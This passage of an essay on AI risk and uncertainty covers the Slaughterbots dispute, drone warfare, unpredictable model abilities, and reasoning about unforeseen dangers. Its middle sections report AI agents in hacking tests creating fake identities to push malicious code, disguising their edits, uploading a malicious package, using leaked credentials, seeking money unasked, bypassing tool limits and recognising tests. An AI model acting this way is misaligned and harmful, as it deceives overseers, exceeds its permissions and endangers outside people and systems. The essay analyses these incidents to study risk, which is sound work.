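If no person sends the robot to do harm, the risk is accident or misalignment rather than misuse. A robot could hurt someone because it misjudged where a hand was, and neither checks on buyers nor police intelligence would prevent that. A robot that set out to hurt someone for reasons of its own would be much stranger. We can't judge how likely that is from the robot tests, because a person chose the task in each of them.

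People easily confuse these versions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior US defence official. The official assured him that there was no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had come to talk about people using the weapons to kill other people, and he then decided to make a film.

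### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, lasts just under eight minutes. On stage, a fictional chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them with a small explosive charge. Swarms of these drones then hunt down politicians and student activists, and nobody knows who sent them. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film, and its drones are computer-generated.

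Russell wanted to show what happens when a weapon no longer needs a person to operate it. Using ten thousand rifles takes ten thousand soldiers, but a few people could launch ten thousand autonomous drones. He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. He told Crowder that 90% reliability would be enough for an autonomous drone, and that "even 50 percent would be fine." He guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce such a weapon in less than two years, without a research breakthrough.

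In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he works, Scharre called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument. He broke its scenario into assumptions, as one can also do with the humanoid impostor. In his view it needs four: governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence against them works, governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can organise huge coordinated attacks. He judged that these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film, and later told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that a growing threat also gives people more incentive to invest in countermeasures.

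Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) includes long extracts from their article. They pointed out that manufacturers already mass-produced the Switchblade, a small drone made to kill people, although it still needed a radio link to an operator. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 unarmed Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and the drones coordinated their own flight. They cited the German bombing of Britain in the Second World War to challenge Scharre's confidence in defences. After nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, which was less effective than at the start.

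They also estimated that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion would probably buy millions of small autonomous drones if a black market existed. At $500 each, it would buy 4 million. But that assumes the group spends nothing on anything else, and that it can find a seller, store the drones and launch them before anyone notices. Scharre's third and fourth assumptions are about those steps, and a low price doesn't show that those assumptions hold. Similarly, the wartime comparison shows that a country with every reason to defend itself can fail for nine months, which is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that defences would go on failing.

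The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre accepted that terrorists could make crude armed drones. Russell accepted that a group with a few dozen drones would have no real reason to make them autonomous, since "you may as well pilot them yourself." They disagreed about whether anyone would get tens of thousands. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and institutions as much as engineering.

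This also affects what a treaty could do. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons. Russell told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to check their customers. Both can be right, since a ban might do a lot to prevent an order for fifty thousand drones even if it did very little to stop someone from building one at home.

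### Small armed drones since the film

By early 2018, armed groups had attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and a Saudi-flagged oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but not on a scale that would make these groups' drones weapons of mass destruction.

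States were the first to use drones on a large scale. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Vladimir Putin said Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in a year and needed many more. A forum essay, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, attributes 80% of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drone strikes and puts the price of an armed drone at $500. Counts of civilian casualties are more reliable because UN monitors verify them. The monitors recorded 328 civilians killed and 2,105 injured in Ukraine in September 2026. Short-range drones caused 562 of these casualties, or 23%, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). In October, weapons of all types killed 372 civilians and injured 1,981, almost twice the total for October 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in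 Armed Conflict* (2026).

Russell and his co-authors were right that small armed drones would become cheap and numerous, but autonomy has mattered less than they expected. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have used drones that strike targets independently in some cases, but not yet widely. Russell had said that tens of thousands of drones would be too many for human pilots. Armies got around this by training many pilots and spreading the attacks over months. Nobody has yet tested his original claim, which was about a few people launching tens of thousands of drones at once.

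The war provides little evidence about Scharre's forecast for terrorists, because both armies belong to states with factories and trained crews. But it is evidence against treating his point about countermeasures as reassurance. Short-range drones killed or injured hundreds of civilians in a single month, even though jamming, nets and guns all exist. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, concludes that governments should fund research on defences before they need them.

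Russell put the odds of a treaty ban within ten years at less than even, and his pessimism has held up. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement by the middle of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

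### What the impostor story is good for

The story is most useful as a list of four conditions to recheck, because they change at different speeds. A planner who dismissed the story in August 2026 because robots were clumsy would have had to reconsider that reason by November, while the objection that attackers have simpler methods would not have needed revision. Writing down each reason separately shows which ones will become outdated.

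The story also suggests some safeguards that would be useful even if it isn't true. A robot whose arms physically cannot enter the space around a person is safer whether the danger comes from an intruder, a hidden trigger or a bad guess about a coffee cup. Requiring manufacturers to identify their customers would help investigators trace a misused robot of any shape, although a buyer with a false identity might still evade the rule.

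The human face makes the story memorable, but it is the detail that matters least. A guard who learned to look for machines pretending to be people would ignore an ordinary delivery robot, or a voice on the phone asking to have a door unlocked. Large numbers of crude machines can also be dangerous, although the story suggests that the danger is a single, nearly perfect one. The drones in Ukraine are crude, and cheap enough that their users can afford to lose many of them.

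Because the story depends on someone intending harm, it also draws attention away from accidents. Suppose all 82,000 humanoids projected for 2026 performed as in Rachman and colleagues' example, each making 10,000 movements a day and getting 1% of them wrong. They would make 8.2 million mistakes a day. If only one mistake in a million injured somebody, about eight people would still be hurt each day. Barez says it is unsettled whether the user, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the model would be liable.

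## Whether machines smarter than people are unpredictable, and whether that makes them dangerous

A robot that gets 1% of its movements wrong is a risk in Knight's sense, because an engineer can estimate how many mistakes it will make tomorrow. People who worry that machines smarter than humans are unpredictable mean something else, and they mean different things by it. Some mean that we can't foresee what such a machine will do next. Others mean that we can't foresee, before training it, what abilities it will have, how it will behave in a setting where nobody has tried it, or how people and governments will react to it. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

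### Predicting a smarter player's moves

The oldest version of the worry is that people could not predict the actions of a machine smarter than they are. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this point a singularity because our models of the world would stop working there. He said science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, when they tried and failed to imagine the far future. A writer could not work out what a far cleverer character would think of without being that clever too.

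Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the term Vingean uncertainty for the way an observer becomes less sure of a machine's next action, but more sure of the result, as the machine gets smarter. An amateur playing a top chess program can't predict its moves, since if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can be nearly certain that she will lose.

Yudkowsky distinguishes this unpredictability from randomness. Suppose the amateur assigns a probability to each move the program might make, and her figures are accurate, so that moves she rates at 10% turn up 10% of the time. If a random number generator chose moves with exactly those probabilities, her forecasts would be just as good, but her opponent would be much weaker. She knows that the program's moves lead to checkmate, which she can't say of the generator's.

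Her confidence depends on facts that we may not have about an AI system. She knows the rules of chess, she knows that the program is playing to win, and she has seen its record. If it might be trying to lose, she can't predict the result. The program's advantage also depends on the starting position, because even a world champion who starts without a queen will lose to many weaker players. The example supports the claim that a much smarter machine will usually get what it aims for if its position is not too weak, but it doesn't help us predict what the machine will aim for.

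In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

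The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, but it is weaker than it sounds, because people who cannot predict every decision may still predict most of them, or all the important ones. The proof also covers only people working unaided. A developer does not need great intelligence to give a copy of a system the same input and watch what it does. The copy's behaviour is a better guide the more closely the test resembles the real setting.

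### Abilities that nobody forecast

Developers also struggle to predict a model's abilities before they train it. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power and data. Particular skills don't improve as smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

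Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues called such skills emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, a model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If its accuracy on each digit climbs steadily to 90%, its score for whole answers rises to 66%, which looks like a leap to a researcher who counts only complete answers.

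This was a good correction to the idea that abilities appear suddenly, but it helps forecasters less than one might hope. Someone who wants a sum done needs all four digits to be correct. To forecast when a model will be useful, a forecaster has to know which smooth measure to follow and what level on it is high enough for the task.

In 2026 even the loss departed from its earlier trend, at least at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for log-perplexity, a standard form of the loss, for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Normally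 each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, so a faster fall needs explaining.

There may be an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The post treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. The philosopher Toby Ord has also wondered whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. If the catch-up story is right, the change surprised outsiders more than it surprised OpenAI's staff, who knew what they had fixed, and some of what people call the unpredictability of AI comes from secrecy.

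Neither explanation would help predict which capabilities will appear at which level of loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the new chart that nobody had predicted this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that this forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In an example from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

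The clearest surprise of 2026 was in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run that finished. The costs and times below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

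| Model | Simulated network | Full solutions | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer." The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the designers knew about most of those conditions when they expected the network to last longer.

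The experts correctly predicted that AI would get better at hacking, but they underestimated how fast. AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by itself, based on how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the projected growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Newer models have since beaten that projection too. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress can correct for it, so this is a much milder kind of ignorance than Vinge's wall.

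Surprising abilities also matter to people who study misuse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. The unforeseen ability made a familiar crime easier, so those researchers needed to update their existing scenarios rather than replace them.

### Behaviour outside the tests

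In July 2026, AISI set seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35, and the other five models never did.

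In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI wrote that the behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate."

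The institute could later explain part of this. In some runs, faulty instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. But in some runs an agent went outside the exercise even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

In October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into the model's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Developers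 therefore can't learn how a model will act just by asking it which actions would be wrong.

Anthropic had already run into similar trouble in its own tests. It told its models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its September assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

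The same assessment concludes that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults: reasoning that favours carrying on with the task, and recklessness in pursuing it. So the behaviour was imaginable, but the company failed to predict how bad it could get and where it would appear.

Smaller cases are even less surprising. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effect. Although these actions were unintended, a security engineer could have listed most of them beforehand, because people try the same tricks.

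Newer Claude models behave better on these tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests. The second explanation is plausible because METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 finding that recent models are getting better at telling tests of alignment from tests of ability. If a model behaves well because it has noticed something fake about its surroundings, we can't infer much about what it will do elsewhere. Newer models also aren't always better behaved. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked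 software without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### How people react

People's reactions are hard to foresee partly because people react to each other's rules. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. That shift would be another example of displacement, though the companies making it may mean well.

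Institutions can also react too slowly. AISI gave its agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Some reactions reduce harm. During the July test, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage, though AISI had not arranged this. Being unsure how society or machines will behave is therefore not a reason to expect only disaster.

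### From unpredictable to dangerous

To get from "we can't predict it" to "it is dangerous", an argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems more capable than people and set them to pursue objectives.
2. People won't be able to foresee what such a system will do.
3. Harmful results make up a large share of what it might do.
4. People won't be able to undo the harm.

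The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat, citing his survey in which 67.5% of respondents expected it to be more than 25 years away. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) objected that the survey had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They wrote that the danger comes from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives, and that it does not require a machine to become conscious or malevolent.

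That sentence covers foresight and irreversibility, but it brings in the premise about harmful results only by mentioning objectives. Dafoe and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with raising the problem. He warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

Irreversibility matters more here than people usually notice, because it can justify caution even when good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 a year or a loss of 10 a year, and that we care about the next ten years. If we can withdraw it after one bad year, deploying it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 on average. If we can never withdraw it, deploying it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. Waiting a year to find out whether the system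 is good, and deploying it only if it is, is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45.

So Dafoe and Russell don't need to be pessimists to recommend care. But the calculation only works if the year of waiting teaches us something and the harm is irreversible. In July 2026, AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, so the incident was easy to stop once noticed. But it had gone unnoticed for about three days, and a system that could copy itself elsewhere might have done so in that time.

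### What could tilt the odds

Without a reason to expect harm, not knowing what an AI system will do supports hope as much as fear. The system might find a medical treatment that nobody had imagined, for example. Assigning 50–50 odds to good and bad outcomes doesn't help, because the odds depend on how we divide the possibilities. Adding a third category, "not very important", would change the probability of each from a half to a third.

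In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separate easy predictions from hard ones. They consider the result of building superintelligence with current methods easy to predict, though they can't foresee how events would lead there. Similarly, someone who buys a lottery ticket can't name the winning number but can be nearly certain of losing.

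The argument is that developers don't write an AI's aims into it. They train the system, and the resulting drives may only loosely match what training rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with similarly strange aims would use the world's matter and energy in ways that leave no room for people, and it would win any conflict. On this view, only a small fraction of possible aims would include our survival, so the vast majority would be harmful.

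The chess example supports the claim about winning, given a strong enough starting position. The claim about aims has more serious critics. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that we can't count possible aims and treat training as a random draw among them. The same reasoning would imply that neural networks never work on new data, because the great majority of functions that fit the training examples fail elsewhere. Networks often do work on new data, because training favours some solutions over others. This reply defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours aims we would like. Yudkowsky and Soares could still rely on the sweetener example, which is about what training favours.

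The evidence from 2026 is mixed on this point. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on, so training can shift behaviour as intended even in cases it doesn't cover. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and its checks before release had missed how severe it was. Developers can evidently influence how a model tends to behave more easily than they can verify it.

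Another proposed reason to expect danger is that very different aims call for the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued, years before today's models, that a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Mythos 5 provided a small example. It needed an email address to upload its package, a phone number to get the address, and money to pay for the number, so it looked for cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. But it sought the money only for the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of aims beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. The episode is evidence that hard tasks lead systems to acquire resources, but much weaker evidence that a system would keep acquiring them after the task was over.

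Russell has suggested a more mathematical reason. A system that optimises some quantities and ignores the rest will often push the ignored ones to extremes if doing so gives even a slight advantage. A delivery robot told only to minimise travel time will drive through flower beds whenever that saves a second. We can add flower beds to its instructions, but this solution is less reassuring for a system with many more options than we have, because we can't mention what we haven't thought of. Reasoning about such gaps is a problem of unawareness, which needs separate treatment.

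One reason to expect less danger is that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers point out in a 2023 article in *Noema* magazine. They expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity for this reason, and they think mutual benefit is far more likely than competition. But dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment. People depend on dairy cows for milk and don't always treat them well. The dependence also lasts only until machines can do the mining, manufacturing and maintenance, as the four researchers acknowledge. They thought that was a long way off because robotics was developing much more slowly than AI and was unlikely to catch up. By November 2026, robots were passing more than twice as many tasks on Playground's benchmarks as a year earlier, though from a low base, and they were still far from running a supply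 chain.

None of these tilts settles the matter by itself. But they change the question from how unpredictable the machines are to what their training makes them aim for, which researchers can investigate.

### Whether anyone could test the argument

Critics also charge that the argument can't be tested. If an AI system behaves well, a believer can say that it isn't smart enough yet or is hiding its aims, and if it behaves badly, the believer can count that as confirmation. Etzioni touched on this in his response to Dafoe and Russell, when he wrote that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

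The charge is fair against the full claim made by Yudkowsky and Soares. A decisive test would require building a superintelligence, and if they are right, no one would survive to use the result. Their confidence therefore rests entirely on their reasoning, and a reader who doubts one of its steps has no test result to settle the question.

The individual steps are easier to test. If training usually produces the aims developers wanted, models should behave in unfamiliar settings much as they do in familiar ones. If resources are useful for almost any goal, models with more demanding tasks should try to acquire more of them. Researchers could record a prediction of how often the next model will take unsanctioned actions in an unfamiliar setting. A steady fall in that rate as models became more capable would be evidence against the pessimists, and a rise would be evidence against the optimists.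 At present the rate seems to be rising for one of the two leading American companies' models and falling for the other's, but both results are weaker evidence because models are getting better at recognising tests.

Some predictions about abilities can be tested by waiting, and confident dismissals of those have a poor record too. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against certainty, but people tell it because Rutherford was wrong, and they rarely retell the many dismissals that turned out to be correct.

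### Worst cases and present harms

Bruce Schneier objects to movie-plot threats, but he is just as hard on general worry when people imagine the worst and then act as though it were certain. In a 2010 essay on worst-case thinking, he argues that such people consider the drawbacks of acting but not the benefits, and unfairly demand proof that the disaster they imagine is impossible. The same thinking can be used to argue against a nuclear plant, because it might melt down, or for one, because without it the country might run short of power and collapse into disorder. Worst of all, in his view, people treat ignorance as a reason when they argue from what they can imagine instead of what they know.

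This is a good answer to anyone who says only that nobody can rule out a superintelligence killing everybody, because nobody can rule out AI preventing the next pandemic either. It is a weaker answer to people who give reasons to think such a catastrophe is likely, because they are making a claim about probability, as Schneier asks them to. Dafoe and Russell also reject the complaint that warnings about AI ignore its benefits. They say that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not overlooking the value of cheap electricity.

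Richards and colleagues draw a different conclusion from unpredictability. They write that the unknowns grow exponentially as we forecast further ahead, so planning around such forecasts is impractical. They therefore argue that people should concentrate on existing harms, such as surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited attention. They liken the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

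An infinite loss would indeed make any comparison meaningless, but a worry isn't Pascalian if its probability is substantial. In the survey that Dafoe and Russell cite, more than half of the leading AI researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity overall. Bad outcomes here include some much milder than extinction, and experts can be wrong, but 15% is far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspicious.

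The *Noema* argument also has an internal tension. If distant forecasts are too uncertain to plan around, confidence that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely" isn't justified either. To resolve this, it proposes watching for checkpoints, such as fully automated supply chains or AI control of weapons of mass destruction, which would show in advance that the danger was becoming real. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, since nobody has to predict a date. But it works only if people notice each checkpoint and respond in time, and AISI's experience with internet access shows that even a specialist institute can be late. Whether to halt development when a checkpoint is reached is a separate question about how to protect against the danger.

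Some unpredictable harms have also become present ones since 2023. Richards and colleagues wanted more attention to AI that manipulates people, which they said human scammers often direct. In July 2026, AI posing as several people tried to manipulate a software maintainer without any scammer directing it. The maintainer's ordinary caution about code from strangers still worked.

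## Reasoning about dangers nobody has thought of

To give an event a probability, a person has to be able to say what the event is. Probability theory divides 100% among a list of possibilities that don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. Under Knightian uncertainty, people know the list but not the probabilities. Unawareness is worse, because a danger that nobody has thought of isn't on the list.

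### What goes wrong when the list is incomplete

Suppose $50,000 is missing from a firm's account. The firm's analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a fake supplier took it, a 30% chance that somebody stole a password, and a 20% chance that an employee is dishonest. She then checks the login records and rules out the stolen password. By Bayes' rule, she should scale up the other two probabilities in proportion, to 71% for the fake supplier and 29% for the dishonest employee.

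In fact, the firm's AI assistant misread an ordinary message and paid the wrong account, so nobody stole anything. The analyst's evidence was good and she used it correctly, but it made her more confident in two false explanations. More evidence may not help until somebody thinks of the assistant as a possible cause, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

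### Revising beliefs after a discovery

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for revising beliefs once somebody thinks of a new possibility. Karni and Vierø point out that in standard theory the set of possibilities can only shrink as people learn, while in history it has often grown. Columbus could have anticipated reaching India, turning back or drowning, but not discovering a new continent. Sometimes people know about an action and an outcome but miss the link between them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls, and the doctors didn't know that mosquitoes carry yellow fever.

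Under the rule, adding a new possibility reduces the probability of each old one by the same proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose the analyst learns that the assistant can send payments before she checks the login records, and she gives this explanation a probability of 20%. The probability of each other explanation then falls by a fifth.

| Explanation | Before the discovery | After it | If she later rules out the assistant |
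|---|---|---|---|
| Fake supplier | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Stolen password | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Dishonest employee | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Assistant's mistake | Not on the list | 20% | 0% |

The last column shows where the name comes from. If she rules out the assistant by ordinary Bayesian learning, she returns to her original probabilities, so the discovery is the same step in reverse. She chose the 20% herself, and 5% or 60% would have satisfied the rule equally well.

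Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the part about ratios fails in many ordinary cases. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are probably having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, because a party would also explain the lie that made you suspicious. A defender of the rule could say that the discovery left the ratios unchanged and a separate piece of learning then changed them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happened after the suggestion that could count as a second piece of evidence.

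The same thing could happen to the analyst. If she suspected an employee because the payment went out from inside the firm at 3 a.m., learning about the assistant should also make her take the fake supplier more seriously, since the assistant works at night and might have paid a false invoice. The rule is safe only when the new possibility doesn't change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the rule to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities, but an analyst still has to judge what a discovery implies for the rest of her list. A newly discovered AI ability will often affect several known dangers at once.

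### Leaving room for the unknown

People can also expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. Someone might go to a film festival partly to find kinds of film she has never heard of, and she can still decide whether going is better than staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson suggest we should be most open to such discoveries when a situation is new or very complex, especially if similar situations have surprised us before. Radical new technology is one of their main examples.

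An analyst can allow for dangers she hasn't thought of by adding a line for "something else" to her list. Steele and Stefánsson let this line stand for whatever she suspects she has left out. She couldn't use it for everything she has missed, because she would need some grasp of all possibilities to know what that covers. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine, and who give a value to outcomes that may not exist.

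Steele and Stefánsson apply the idea to a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might think the plan better than doing nothing in every case she can describe, and still reject it because nobody has tried it on that scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan is better than doing nothing by 10 on average in the cases she can describe, and that she puts a 10% chance on a case she can't describe. Rejecting the plan makes sense only if she expects it to be worse than doing nothing by more than 90 on average in the cases she can't describe, since 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.1 × −90 = −9.

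This turns a vague unease into two numbers that other people can question, though it doesn't show that she is right. They can ask why she chose 10%, and why she expects the surprise to be very bad when it might be very good. Someone who opposes an AI system because of its unknown effects should be able to answer the same two questions.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that if a person can predict how discoveries will change her estimate on average, she should change it now. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious incident at 4%, but thinks that after another year of research she is equally likely to say 4% or 10%. She should say 7% now. This applies only if she trusts her later judgement and can describe the estimates she might reach, but it is useful advice for anyone who has repeatedly had to raise the same kind of forecast.

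### Estimating what is missing from a record

The "something else" line still needs a number, and for some problems we can estimate one from a record of past events. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method he had worked out with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) explains, they needed to estimate probabilities in natural language, where many possible words and phrases don't appear in a given sample. If they had simply counted how often each one appeared, they would have given the missing ones a probability of zero.

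The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations.

If a database holds 200 AI incidents, and 12 types of incident appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate comes from treating each incident in turn as if it were the next one. Someone who had seen the other 199 would already have seen its type, except in the 12 cases where the type appears only once.

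Security researchers use the same calculation in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses Good–Turing to put an upper limit on the risk that a long test without failures has missed an error. The limit covers only errors the fuzzer could have reached.

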